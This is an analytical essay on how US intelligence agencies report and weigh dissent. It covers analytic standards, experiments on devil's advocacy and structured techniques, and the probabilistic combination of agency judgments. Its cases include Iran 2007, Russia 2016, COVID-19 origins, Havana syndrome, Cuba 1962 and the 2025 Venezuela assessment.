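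Drafters must both report dissent and analyse alternatives, because doing one does not fulfil the other duty. If INR thinks a programme does not exist, the drafters must tell readers that INR holds this view, even if they have discussed the possibility themselves. A paper that fully reports two agencies' positions may still leave out a third explanation that neither agency holds.

The seventh standard is weaker than the old custom in one respect, because it does not require a paper to name the agency that disagrees, give its reasons or put the disagreement in a particular place. INR's doubt about African uranium, printed 60 pages after the claim it disputed, would arguably have met the standard. The act partly corrects this by requiring estimates to include the agencies' alternative views, but most intelligence papers are not estimates.

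The directive has had two technical amendments since 2015, neither aimed at these standards. The first made the Director's ombuds the head of a network of ombuds across the agencies. The released copy seems to date this amendment to 21 January 2022, but that cannot be right, because the amendment cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022. The second requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive training in the standards every year.

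Nothing appears to have replaced the directive in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it and marked other directives as withdrawn. But the office that enforces it has shrunk. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the acting Director had removed about 50 staff within days that June. In October, Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported that the official in charge of the office's analytic work was gaining powers while the office's relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense.

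### Whether assigned critics work as well as sincere ones

The requirement to analyse alternatives assumes that people can usefully argue for views they do not hold. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* by exposing people working on a problem either to someone who sincerely held a minority view or to one of three versions of a devil's advocate. Those who heard the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who heard any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more support for the position they already held.

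One plausible reason is that listeners can dismiss a role-player's argument as part of the job, but wonder what they have missed when a colleague risks disapproval to make the same argument. An assigned critic can also stop when the exercise ends, whereas a sincere one keeps looking for evidence, as the Energy Department's analysts did when they found the Iraqi rocket that matched the tubes.

These were short laboratory tasks, and they do not show that assigned criticism is worthless. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only received an expert's recommendation. Together, the studies suggest using a sincere dissenter if there is one and an assigned critic otherwise.

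### Whether structured techniques improve judgments

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures such as devil's advocacy that are meant to expose weak assumptions and bring out alternatives. In a RAND review, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that the agencies had not systematically checked whether the techniques worked. In a small sample of intelligence papers, they found that those using the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. This breadth is the aim of the fourth standard, but covering more possibilities does not necessarily make a paper more accurate. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already called for a broad treatment.

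Later experiments tested accuracy directly, using a technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for their first answer.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or to work without it on a problem where the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a related paper, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported that analysts without the training were slightly more accurate, and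 that averaging several analysts' answers improved accuracy far more than the technique did.

This evidence is too limited to reject the method, since it comes from fifty analysts working on one artificial problem, and those using the method skipped steps. It is still some of the most direct evidence available, because the participants were working analysts and the problem had a known answer. It does not support the belief that listing hypotheses makes analysts more accurate. There is still a case for showing readers alternatives, because a policymaker may need to know what could happen if the main judgment is wrong, even if writing the section did not improve that judgment.

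### When the requirement becomes a ritual

Critics worry that analysts will write an alternatives section only because the rules require one. At the 2020 conference, Jim Marchio of the National Intelligence University said that intermittent emphasis on the standards might have turned them into a box-checking exercise, according to CENTRA Technology. Such an exercise could discourage critical thought. Other participants complained that managers often rewarded analysts for how many papers they published, which gives busy analysts a reason to add a weak alternative and dismiss it in two sentences.

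The way reviewers score papers may encourage this. The researcher Tim van Gelder describes the Director's rating scale, which gives a paper 0 to 3 points on each of the nine standards except the eighth. That standard, on accurate judgments, uses labels instead of numbers. Two raters assess each paper and agree on a score, and a third checks the result.

Van Gelder's colleagues, Marcoci and others, tested the scale in a 2019 study, *Better Together*. They found that individual raters agreed poorly, but combining the scores of three independent raters produced reasonably reliable results. The official method also uses three people but has them confer, so the study is encouraging but indirect evidence for that method.

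Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. In a focus group after the study, raters suggested that the scale encouraged people to look for superficial signs that a paper met a standard. This is a serious problem for the fourth standard, because checking that a paper has a section on alternatives is much quicker than judging whether it considered the right ones. To judge that, a rater has to work out what the right alternatives were, which van Gelder thinks may be as much work as writing the paper.

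The seventh standard has a similar weakness. Because one score covers both, a paper that carefully explains how its judgment has changed could earn a good mark even if it omits another agency's objection. If managers add up the scores, a paper with no alternatives could still get 21 points out of 24. Van Gelder does not know whether the office calculates totals, but he would be surprised if nobody did.

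The objection is good against the scoring but weaker against the requirement. The directive requires only plausible alternatives, in a form that suits the paper, so an analyst who invents a feeble one has not met it. Reviewers could discourage feeble alternatives by crediting only those with a stated likelihood and at least one indicator that readers could later check. They could also ask whether any agency holds the view. If one does, its analysts should write and sign the passage, since they know the best evidence for the view and have a reason to present it well.

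Required alternatives can also protect analysts who would be afraid to dissent, a use that critics overlook. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. An analyst who would not sign a dissent in those conditions might still make the same argument in a section that the directive requires someone to write. Readers would then see the argument without learning that the analyst believed it.

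## Disagreement, low confidence and the counting of agencies

When an estimate shows the agencies on each side of a question, readers tend to count them, but a count doesn't distinguish between disagreements about what is true, how likely it is and how good the evidence is. It also doesn't show how far apart the agencies are. An agency that puts a claim at 52 percent is counted on the opposite side from one at 48 percent, though the two barely disagree, and on the same side as one at 95 percent.

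### Iran's nuclear halt

Treverton reprints the key judgments of the 2007 estimate on Iran, in which the agencies put two differences in brackets. All the agencies had high confidence that the 2003 halt in Iran's nuclear weapons programme had lasted at least several years. In one of the brackets, the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council said that, because of gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire programme.

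Energy and the Council accepted that the known work had stopped. They were less sure than the others that the agencies knew about all of it, so they differed over the quality of the evidence. The Council was also in charge of the estimate, so it recorded a reservation about a text it was responsible for.

The other bracketed note concerned likelihood. The agencies judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. INR thought Iran was unlikely to manage this before 2013, because it expected technical and organisational problems. Both judgments could be right, since 2013 to 2015 falls inside the majority's range. A reader who only counted INR as a dissenter would have thought the disagreement was much larger.

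Each bracketed note appeared next to the judgment it qualified and included a reason. After the problems over Iraq, the National Intelligence Council had made sure to explain agencies' differences and show them in the key judgments.

Both the main judgment and the reservation have held up fairly well. Senior intelligence officials were still repeating the estimate's main findings in early 2012. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some relevant activities had continued afterward.

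### Russia's aims in 2016

In January 2017 the Director of National Intelligence published an assessment by the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. All three agencies judged that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election, and that he and his government had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in the judgment about helping Trump, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

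That May, Admiral Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, told senators that this judgment had weaker sourcing than the others, though he still agreed with it. Readers who took "moderate" to mean that the NSA doubted Russia had favoured Trump were therefore mistaken. Others exaggerated the agreement. Several news organisations had to correct stories that credited the assessment to all 17 agencies then in the intelligence community, when only three had written it.

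The Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, spent years examining the assessment. In April 2020 it reported that the agencies had made a coherent and well-constructed case, and that the analysts it interviewed said they had faced no political pressure. The committee also thought the agencies' different confidence levels were justified and properly presented.

The question came up again in the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, had ordered his analysts to examine how the agencies produced the assessment. The reviewers questioned whether the judgment about Putin's preference deserved high confidence, as DiResta describes in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* (2025). They also criticised "procedural anomalies and tradecraft issues". But according to The Japan Times (2025),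 they praised the assessment's "analytic rigor", called it defensible overall and found no reason to retract the judgment.

Stars and Stripes (2025) noted that Ratcliffe had been a vocal supporter of Trump in Congress and had aggressively questioned the special counsel who investigated Russian interference. The reviewers' decision to let the judgment stand is therefore more persuasive than it would have been under a director who wanted to defend it. Their doubt about the confidence level also deserves attention, because the NSA had reached a similar view in 2017 without such a director. The Senate committee was more comfortable with the CIA's "high" confidence. But the dispute is about the strength of the evidence, and lowering the CIA's confidence to "moderate" would not have changed what the agencies thought Putin wanted.

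### The origins of COVID-19

The agencies have disagreed about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In 2021 President Biden gave them 90 days to study the question, and they published the results in the *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. They considered two explanations plausible. One was that somebody caught the virus from an infected animal. The other was a laboratory-associated incident, which could mean an accident during an experiment or a researcher catching the virus while collecting samples from animals.

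Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence. Three could not choose, because some of their analysts leaned one way, some the other, and some thought the two explanations equally likely.

The agencies attributed the split largely to how each weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. Those that favoured a natural origin noted that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, and that Chinese officials seemed not to have known about the virus in advance. They also reasoned that far more hunters, farmers and merchants than laboratory workers have contact with animals. The agency that favoured a laboratory origin stressed that researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did risky work on coronaviruses, apparently without adequate precautions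 at times. It also noted that the first recorded clusters of cases were all in Wuhan.

Secret information did little to settle the matter. During a two-day exercise in June 2021, analysts from across the intelligence community checked individual reports against both explanations. Most reports were consistent with both, and the analysts did not believe the rest. In the agencies' terms, the evidence was not "diagnostic", meaning it did not help them tell the two explanations apart.

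The count has changed twice since then:

| Date of assessment | Natural exposure | Laboratory-associated incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the Council | One agency | Three agencies |
| March 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI and Energy Department | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI, Energy Department and CIA | Apparently one agency |

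The FBI was the only agency that favoured a laboratory incident as the origin of COVID-19 in 2021, as its director confirmed in 2023. By then, the Department of Energy had moved from undecided to the same view, reportedly with low confidence. ODNI (2023), published that June, gave the agencies' positions as of March. It noted that Energy and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident "for different reasons", but did not give those reasons.

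No single document gave the public a complete account. In 2021 the agencies published their confidence levels and reasons without identifying themselves. ODNI's 2023 report named three of the agencies but left out the confidence levels and most of the reasons. A reader of the 2023 report could see that Energy and the FBI agreed, but not that the FBI had been more confident.

The CIA made its choice public on 25 January 2025. It assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but still considered both plausible, according to its statement in The Washington Times (2025). CP24 (2025) reported that the finding did not come from any new intelligence. The previous director, William Burns, had asked for the work under Biden, and the analysts finished it before Ratcliffe arrived. Ratcliffe chose to release it two days after he was sworn in.

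In the 2007 Iran estimate, the agencies explained that low confidence generally meant the information was questionable, too fragmentary for solid conclusions, or from sources that worried them. It does not mean that a judgment is probably wrong. The CIA, for example, thought Covid more likely to have come from a laboratory, but also thought the evidence was poor. The Daily Mail reported in a headline that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which the fact-checkers at Science Feedback rated misleading.

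The CIA may have changed its mind only slightly. An agency that goes from 50 percent to 55 percent moves from undecided to one side of the count, where it counts as much as an agency that goes from 50 to 90. The CIA gave no number, but its low confidence, the lack of new intelligence and its statement that both explanations remained plausible all suggest a small change.

More of the record came out in June 2026, after a nonprofit newsroom sued for it. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a Council memo dated 17 January 2025. According to the memo, the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position" after rereading old reports, examining public sources and consulting experts, and two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting. The government blacked out the agencies'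 names and the reason for the change, so readers can't tell which explanation of COVID's origin the new reporting supported. The memo also describes the intelligence community's plan for an independent panel of outside experts, but it is unclear whether anyone set one up.

Later that month Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, released hundreds of pages on the subject. ODNI's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, referred to the virus's "lab-leak origins" as an established fact but gave no new agency-by-agency assessment to support this. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* still described the agencies as divided. The files referred to a May 2020 paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, that gave the two explanations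 equal weight.

Gabbard's office also reported complaints that officials had pressured people with dissenting views and damaged their careers, and she referred several to the inspector general. If the complaints are true, the earlier counts may have understated support for a laboratory origin. The argument over the remaining secrets continued in late November, when a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence challenged ODNI's claim that it could not release more, as Kamb reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026).

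### Havana syndrome

American officials began reporting headaches, dizziness and strange sensations in Cuba in 2016, and later in other countries. These cases are popularly known as "Havana syndrome", though US intelligence agencies call them anomalous health incidents. In March 2023 most of the agencies that examined them thought it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible.

In ODNI's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024*, five of the seven agencies still thought it very unlikely that a foreign actor was involved, but two had changed their views. One now saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon or a prototype against a small number of the people who reported symptoms. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the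 reported incidents. Both had low confidence in their new judgments.

Summarizing this as "five to two" would group the last two agencies together, although they disagreed about how likely it was that there had been an attack. Six of the seven agencies thought there had probably not been one, and the seventh was undecided. Both of the agencies that had changed their views gave close to even odds that a weapon existed.

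### Why "four agencies to one" is not a probability

The share of agencies favouring a natural origin in the 2021 COVID-19 study depends on who is counted, even though the facts about the virus stay the same. Eight agencies took part, and four of them, or half, favoured a natural origin. Including the National Intelligence Council makes it five out of nine. Comparing the four only with the one agency that took the opposing view makes the share look like 80 percent.

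To combine several agencies' views properly, a reader needs to know how much evidence each one adds. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks at the evidence, so the odds are 1 to 1. An agency studies its evidence and concludes the claim is 60 percent likely. That puts the odds at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, so the evidence has multiplied them by 1.5.

Now suppose that five agencies do this separately and each arrives at 60 percent. If their evidence is independent, a reader can multiply the starting odds by 1.5 five times:

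1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6

Odds of 7.6 to 1 are a probability of 7.6 ÷ 8.6, or about 88 percent. The reader can reasonably be more confident than any of the agencies because each agency has seen only its own fifth of the evidence. "Independent" here means that if the reader already knew whether the claim was true, learning one agency's finding would not help to predict the others' findings.

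If all five agencies got their 60 percent from the same informant, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 only once, and the answer stays at 60 percent. Having five teams read the report gives some protection against one team misreading it, but not against an informant who lies, as Curveball did about Iraq's mobile germ factories. If three of the five agencies share an informant and the other two each have separate evidence, the reader has three independent pieces of evidence, and the answer is about 77 percent.

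Agencies can share background evidence as well as informants. Suppose the history of earlier outbreaks alone makes it 60 percent likely that a virus had a natural origin rather than a laboratory one, and five agencies then find only evidence that fits both explanations equally well. All five will report 60 percent, and their combined estimate should also be 60 percent, because none of them has found evidence that favours either explanation. This may be part of what happened with COVID-19. The agencies that favoured a natural origin all gave weight to that history, and most of the intelligence reports fitted both explanations.

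The calculation is also wrong if the agencies have already pooled their evidence. An agency that has read everything the others have and still estimates 60 percent has taken their evidence into account, so multiplying would count it again. The right combined figure is then much closer to 60 percent than to 88. Agencies normally discuss the evidence while they coordinate an estimate, and before the 2021 assessment they had debated it in two joint exercises.

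Counting agencies is even less informative when one of them dissents. In the table below, four agencies each think a claim is 60 percent likely and a fifth thinks it is probably false. The reader again starts from even odds, and the fifth agency's evidence is independent of the others'.

| Fifth agency's probability that the claim is false | Combined probability that it is true, if the four have independent evidence | Combined probability that it is true, if the four share one source |
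|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% | 27% |
| 90% | 36% | 14% |

The count is four to one in every cell, but the probability ranges from 14 to 77 percent. Readers therefore can't dismiss a lone dissenter, such as the FBI in a 2025 assessment on Venezuela, just because it is outnumbered.

None of this gives a probability for the origin of COVID-19, because the agencies never published the figures needed for the calculation, and confidence levels cannot replace them. The FBI's moderate confidence in 2021 does not by itself outweigh the low confidence of the four agencies on the other side. It describes how good the FBI thought its evidence was, and the other agencies had seen much of the same evidence and judged it differently.

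### What a reader needs besides the count

The most useful addition would be each agency's probability. Words are too vague, even with the official table of terms, which defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent. If five agencies with independent evidence each start from even odds and call something "likely", the combined probability is about 73 percent if they all mean 55 percent and 99.9 percent if they all mean 80 percent.

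A reader also has to know how much of the evidence the agencies share, and whether each side has seen the other's. Energy and the FBI both favoured a laboratory origin, but for "different reasons". If each had good evidence that the other had not considered, their agreement would make a laboratory origin more likely than either thought. If each had examined the other's reasons and found them weak, their agreement would add little. The second situation arose over Iraq, where Energy and the CIA both believed in a revived nuclear programme but rejected or discounted each other's evidence. ODNI's phrase "different reasons" could describe either situation.

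An invented example shows how little space the missing information would take:

*Agencies A to D each put a natural origin at about 60 percent, mainly because earlier outbreaks began in animals. None of them has an important source that the others lack. Agency E puts a laboratory accident at 70 percent because of one informant's report, which A to D have read and do not believe.*

Nobody who read this would multiply the first four agencies' estimates together. A policymaker would next want to know whether the informant is telling the truth, and could ask the agencies what they have done to find out.

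The 2021 assessment did some of this well. The agencies explained both cases at length and described what could change their minds, such as evidence that a Wuhan laboratory had been handling the virus or a close ancestor of it before the outbreak. They also disclosed that the three undecided agencies had analysts on both sides, though estimates usually leave out such divisions within agencies. But a reader still could not tell whether "most likely" meant 55 or 75 percent.

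When an agency changes its position, readers need to know why. New evidence should usually lead other agencies to reconsider. If the agency has only weighed the old evidence differently, as the CIA apparently did in January 2025, the others have less reason to change their positions. Even when secrecy prevents a full explanation, an agency can often disclose that it has no new intelligence, or that it relies on the same reports as the other agencies, without describing those reports.

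Readers also need to know how much the disputed question matters. Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser at the time of the 2007 Iran estimate, later suggested to Treverton that estimates could include a pie chart of everything the United States wanted to know about a subject. The size of each slice would show how important that question was, and the chart could also show what the agencies knew about it. Hadley thought the question of whether Iran was designing a weapon would get a significant slice, but the question of whether it was enriching uranium would get a larger one. The reservation that Energy and the Council recorded was mostly about the weapon question.

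## When a dissent deserves weight

Combining agencies' probabilities makes sense only if each agency reports what its evidence supports. Readers who doubt the main judgment because an agency dissented make the same assumption. They assume that the dissenter knows something relevant and has no stake in the answer, and usually that the silent agencies agreed with the text.

A dissent is evidence against the main judgment only if the agency is more likely to dissent when the judgment is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a reader initially thinks a judgment has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The table uses invented figures for three agencies.

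| Agency | Chance it dissents if the judgment is wrong | Chance it dissents if the judgment is right | Reader's new figure after a dissent | Reader's new figure after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence and speaks freely | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Has a budget that depends on the answer | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Is afraid to dissent | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |

If the agency that speaks freely dissents, the reader multiplies the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 80 ÷ 20, which gives 120 to 70, or 63 percent. A dissent from the agency protecting its budget hardly matters, because that agency would probably have dissented anyway. The frightened agency's dissent should change the reader's odds the most, though its silence should barely change them.

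### Dissents that suit the dissenter

Sherman Kent saw many dissents that matched the dissenting service's budget or doctrine. In the late 1950s his office expected the Soviet Union to add only modestly to its Bison heavy bombers. Air Force intelligence dissented and forecast a much larger force, at a time when the Air Force wanted a large fleet of B-52s.

The Army and Navy did much the same. In the early 1960s the estimators thought Moscow would probably turn to nuclear weapons if a conventional war was indecisive. Army intelligence disagreed. The United States needed a big army if a war in Europe could stay conventional, whereas a nuclear war would mostly be the Air Force's job. During the Vietnam War, the Navy was responsible for stopping boats from carrying supplies down the coast to communist forces in the South. Its records showed that nothing got through, and naval intelligence dissented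 from even a tentative suggestion that something might have, although large quantities of supplies kept turning up near the sea.

The Air Force's bomber forecast was wrong. The Soviet Union built only a small Bison force and relied mainly on missiles. Kent noted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the CIA and the Air Force still differed on how many Bisons already existed. The official figures could also be too low. A year earlier, the estimators had raised their count of another Soviet bomber, the Bear, by about 15 percent.

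A dissent can be right even when the agency behind it has a stake in the answer. The Air Force had as much to gain from a high forecast of Soviet missiles as from a high forecast of bombers, yet its dissent from the 1964 missile forecast was closer to the truth than the main text. Kent, whose office was the target of these dissents, admitted that it might be unfair to trace them to budgets. Army officers had spent their careers believing that the country's safety depended on the Army's strength, and they meant what they wrote. But even a sincere dissent reveals little about the evidence if the agency would have reached the same view on almost any evidence.

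Sometimes the person arguing for a dissent did not believe in it. INR, the State Department's intelligence office, had instructions to consult the department's policy desks, which were far more powerful. Its representatives therefore sometimes came to meetings to defend a desk's policy. Kent's colleagues joked about awarding a "Tiger Medal" to a representative who had fought hard for a view he did not share.

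A dissent that goes against an agency's interests deserves more trust. In 2002, Air Force intelligence objected that Iraq's drones were probably for reconnaissance, playing down an air threat that the Air Force would normally have had reason to emphasize.

### What the dissenter knows

An agency with no stake in a question may still know nothing useful about it. Kent recalls an estimate of what an important Third World country would do if the United States and the Soviet Union went to war. The drafters judged that the country almost certainly would not choose the Soviet side. One agency head dissented, thinking it probably would. Kent could find no hidden motive for the dissent, but it should not have changed anyone's mind, because he could also find no evidence for either view, only weak analogies and gut feeling.

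INR's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme deserved weight because it rested on technical work about the aluminium tubes that other agencies could check. But INR accepted the mistaken judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so its success on one question was a poor guide to its reliability on another in the same estimate.

Other objections have turned out to be wrong. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review, describes a dispute between the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency over Soviet ships sailing to Cuba in August 1962, which the CIA suspected were carrying arms. The dispute delayed the first item on the build-up in one of the CIA's regular bulletins by six days, although the president heard of the CIA's suspicions through a separate daily report. On 29 August the DIA still thought the shipping probably reflected a planned increase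 in trade. That day an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites on the island.

The DIA's objection shows how easily people can forget mistaken objections, although the DIA was not formally dissenting from an estimate. In a covering note, Lehman suggested asking the director whether it was proper to discuss differences between the CIA and the DIA in a paper that would leave the building.

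Nobody seems to have published a systematic tally of dissents, so there is no reliable figure for how often dissenters turn out to be right. Even the main judgments are hard to score. In *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith (1969) describes trying to score them and giving up. By then the agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 estimates, containing at least 25,000 judgments. Most were so easy that a high score would have meant little, and Smith compared it to a major league team's batting average against sandlot amateurs.

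Smith could not check many of the harder judgments. Some predicted how other countries would respond to steps the United States never took. Others may not have come true because US officials read them and acted to prevent what they forecast.

Scoring dissents would avoid one of Smith's problems, because agencies mostly dissent on contested questions, so easy judgments would not inflate the score. But a scorer would have to decide how to score a dissent like INR's in 2002, which was about whether the evidence was adequate. A later discovery about Iraq could not by itself prove that dissent right or wrong. Partial dissents are also hard to score, because both sides can be correct.

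Without a tally, people rely on the cases they remember, which are more often the ones where dissenters were right. Investigators search the files for warnings after a disaster, but nobody holds an inquiry into the agency that objected when the main judgment turns out to be right. If dissenters were right in 20 cases out of 100, and the public heard about 10 of those successes but only 2 of the 80 failures, dissenters would appear to be right in 10 cases out of 12.

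Readers judge the estimates themselves on a similarly small sample. Smith thought senior officials based their opinion of the whole series on two or three papers that had mattered to them. He knew of several bad errors that, as far as he could tell, no senior reader had noticed.

### The unanimous estimate on Cuba

On 19 September 1962, the agencies approved an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They thought Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that basing nuclear missiles on the island would be incompatible with Soviet policy as they understood it. The first missiles had probably landed in the two weeks before the estimate was approved, and a U-2 photographed them on 14 October.

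Lehman found "no dissents and no major disagreements" over the final draft. Kent points out that the draft had gone through all the usual stages of review, at least eight of them, with knowledgeable people at each.

But no eyewitness report of the missiles had reached Washington by 19 September. The CIA had also learned to distrust such reports, because all 211 it had of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962 were false or mistaken. In mid-August it told its current-intelligence analysts not to publish any more such reports until photo interpreters had checked them. The photographs taken by mid-September showed no sites for nuclear missiles.

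Lacking more direct evidence, the agencies relied on Soviet leaders' past behavior, which had been cautious. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," Kent wrote. The inference was reasonable, but every agency drew it from the same history, so their agreement was worth little more than one agency's opinion.

An agency could have found grounds for a dissent. Lehman notes that Moscow had taken unusual risks in Indonesia only a month earlier, when Soviet crews manned submarines on war patrols during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch. He was writing after the crisis, when it was easier to see why those risks mattered, and he concedes that they were far smaller than the risk in Cuba.

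Lehman could find dissent only in the cables that McCone, the director, sent from France. On 7 September McCone told his deputy that he had a "hunch" about missiles. Three days later he reasoned that such extensive and costly air defences were hard to explain unless the Soviets wanted to keep American planes from seeing something, such as missiles. On 20 September, the day after the agencies approved the estimate, he cabled that Moscow might take unexpected risks because a base in Cuba would be such a good bargaining chip.

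McCone had also raised the possibility in person on 21 August, at a meeting that included Attorney General Robert Kennedy, and he briefed the president the next day. Yet Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir of the crisis, which Smith quotes, that no official had ever suggested to the president that the build-up would include such missiles. A dissent printed in the estimate would have made McCone's warning harder to forget.

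It is less clear how much the warning should have changed anyone's estimate. McCone had an argument but no direct evidence, and the drafters could explain the air defences as protection for Castro. A year later, in the dispute over the Tallinn Line, he again saw a more ambitious purpose in Soviet defences than the CIA's analysts did, and that time he was wrong. But even if a dissent does not justify changing an estimate, it can justify looking for more evidence, as McCone's warning about Cuba did. He urged frequent reconnaissance flights, and his pressure led officials to reconsider other ways of photographing the island.

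### The FBI's dissent on Venezuela

In January 2025, Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked for a joint assessment of the links between Venezuela's government and Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, passed the request to the National Intelligence Council. The answer soon had legal consequences, because on 15 March President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport people accused of belonging to the gang. The act applies to a war or an invasion by a foreign nation or government, and Trump claimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government.

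The National Intelligence Council finished its first assessment in late February and issued a second, *Venezuela* (2025), on 7 April. The second was a "sense of the community" memorandum, not a full estimate. It described the gang as a loose network of small cells that were highly unlikely to be smuggling migrants on a large scale. It judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States.

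*Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump's Immigration Argument*, an article by FactCheck.org, sets out their reasons. Venezuelan forces had arrested members of the gang and fought with it for years. The agencies had also seen no sign of the government directing the gang, which they thought would have required enough coordination and money for them to notice. Like the argument that failed in 1962, this one relies on missing evidence, so it depends heavily on how good American intelligence coverage of Venezuela was.

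The FBI dissented in part. Its analysts agreed with the judgment above but also thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies in five countries. The Latin Times, citing The New York Times, reported that the FBI relied on statements by seven detained migrants and had "medium" confidence in its view.

The FBI had relevant information from the interviews, but the other agencies knew about the interviews too and did not find them credible. Detainees could hope for lighter treatment if they blamed the Venezuelan government, and the drafters wrote that they could not verify that some sources who described official support for the gang had access to such information. *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that agencies tend to overvalue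 intelligence they have collected themselves.

An official in the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told FactCheck.org that the FBI's information was the most robust because it came from law enforcement operations against the gang. The official also said that other agencies had put very limited resources into the subject. These are good reasons to trust the FBI about what the gang does in American cities, but weaker reasons to trust it about orders from Caracas, since a gang member arrested in the United States may know little about them.

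The FBI's view also suited the administration's policy. That doesn't show that anyone influenced its analysts, who relied on reports they dated to February 2024, almost a year before Trump returned to office. But it did affect how officials used the dissent. In a speech on 29 April, Trump exaggerated it, claiming the FBI had assessed that "the foreign regime in Venezuela" had sent the gangs to cause violence. He did not mention that the FBI had accepted the Council's main judgment. In the Iraq case, officials had dropped the dissents when they got in the way of a policy.

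### The request to rewrite and the dismissals

On 24 March 2025, nine days after Trump invoked the act, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, asked the Council's acting chairman to "rethink" the first assessment. According to CSIS's account of the leaked emails, he wanted a new version that reflected "basic common sense". On 3 April he wrote to a group of officials that "we need to do some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president.

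Policymakers can legitimately ask analysts to reconsider a question. CSIS points out that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had interviewed more migrants since February, and Joe Kent may have wanted the Council to consider the new information. That could explain his first email, but not the second, in which he gave a political reason for the changes. Gabbard's office called the New York Times report on the emails "false and fabricated".

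Whether or not there was pressure, the April version broadly reaffirmed the February conclusion, reportedly with more context. The drafters also explained, in about half a page, how analysts had weighed the law enforcement sources, so readers could see why the FBI disagreed with the other agencies.

In May, Gabbard removed the acting chairman and his deputy. Curlee writes that Gabbard did so because of the assessment and had the chairman walked out of the building. Gabbard's office accused the two of politicizing intelligence themselves. CSIS found this "extremely difficult to believe" of people who had served for decades, though long service doesn't prove fairness. Curlee also has a stake in the argument, since she passed on the original request and later lost her job at the White House.

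Gabbard's office had also said in April that the gang was acting with the Maduro government's support and that press reports had twisted the intelligence. The memo's release on 5 May showed that the reports were accurate. Even the conservative Washington Examiner's *Intelligence memo disputes Trump claim that Tren de Aragua is coordinating* (2025) concluded that the memo appeared to undermine Trump's accusation. The memo doesn't establish why Gabbard removed the Council's leaders. But analysts elsewhere could see that two senior colleagues had lost their posts after giving the White House an unwelcome answer, and that gave them reason enough to be careful.

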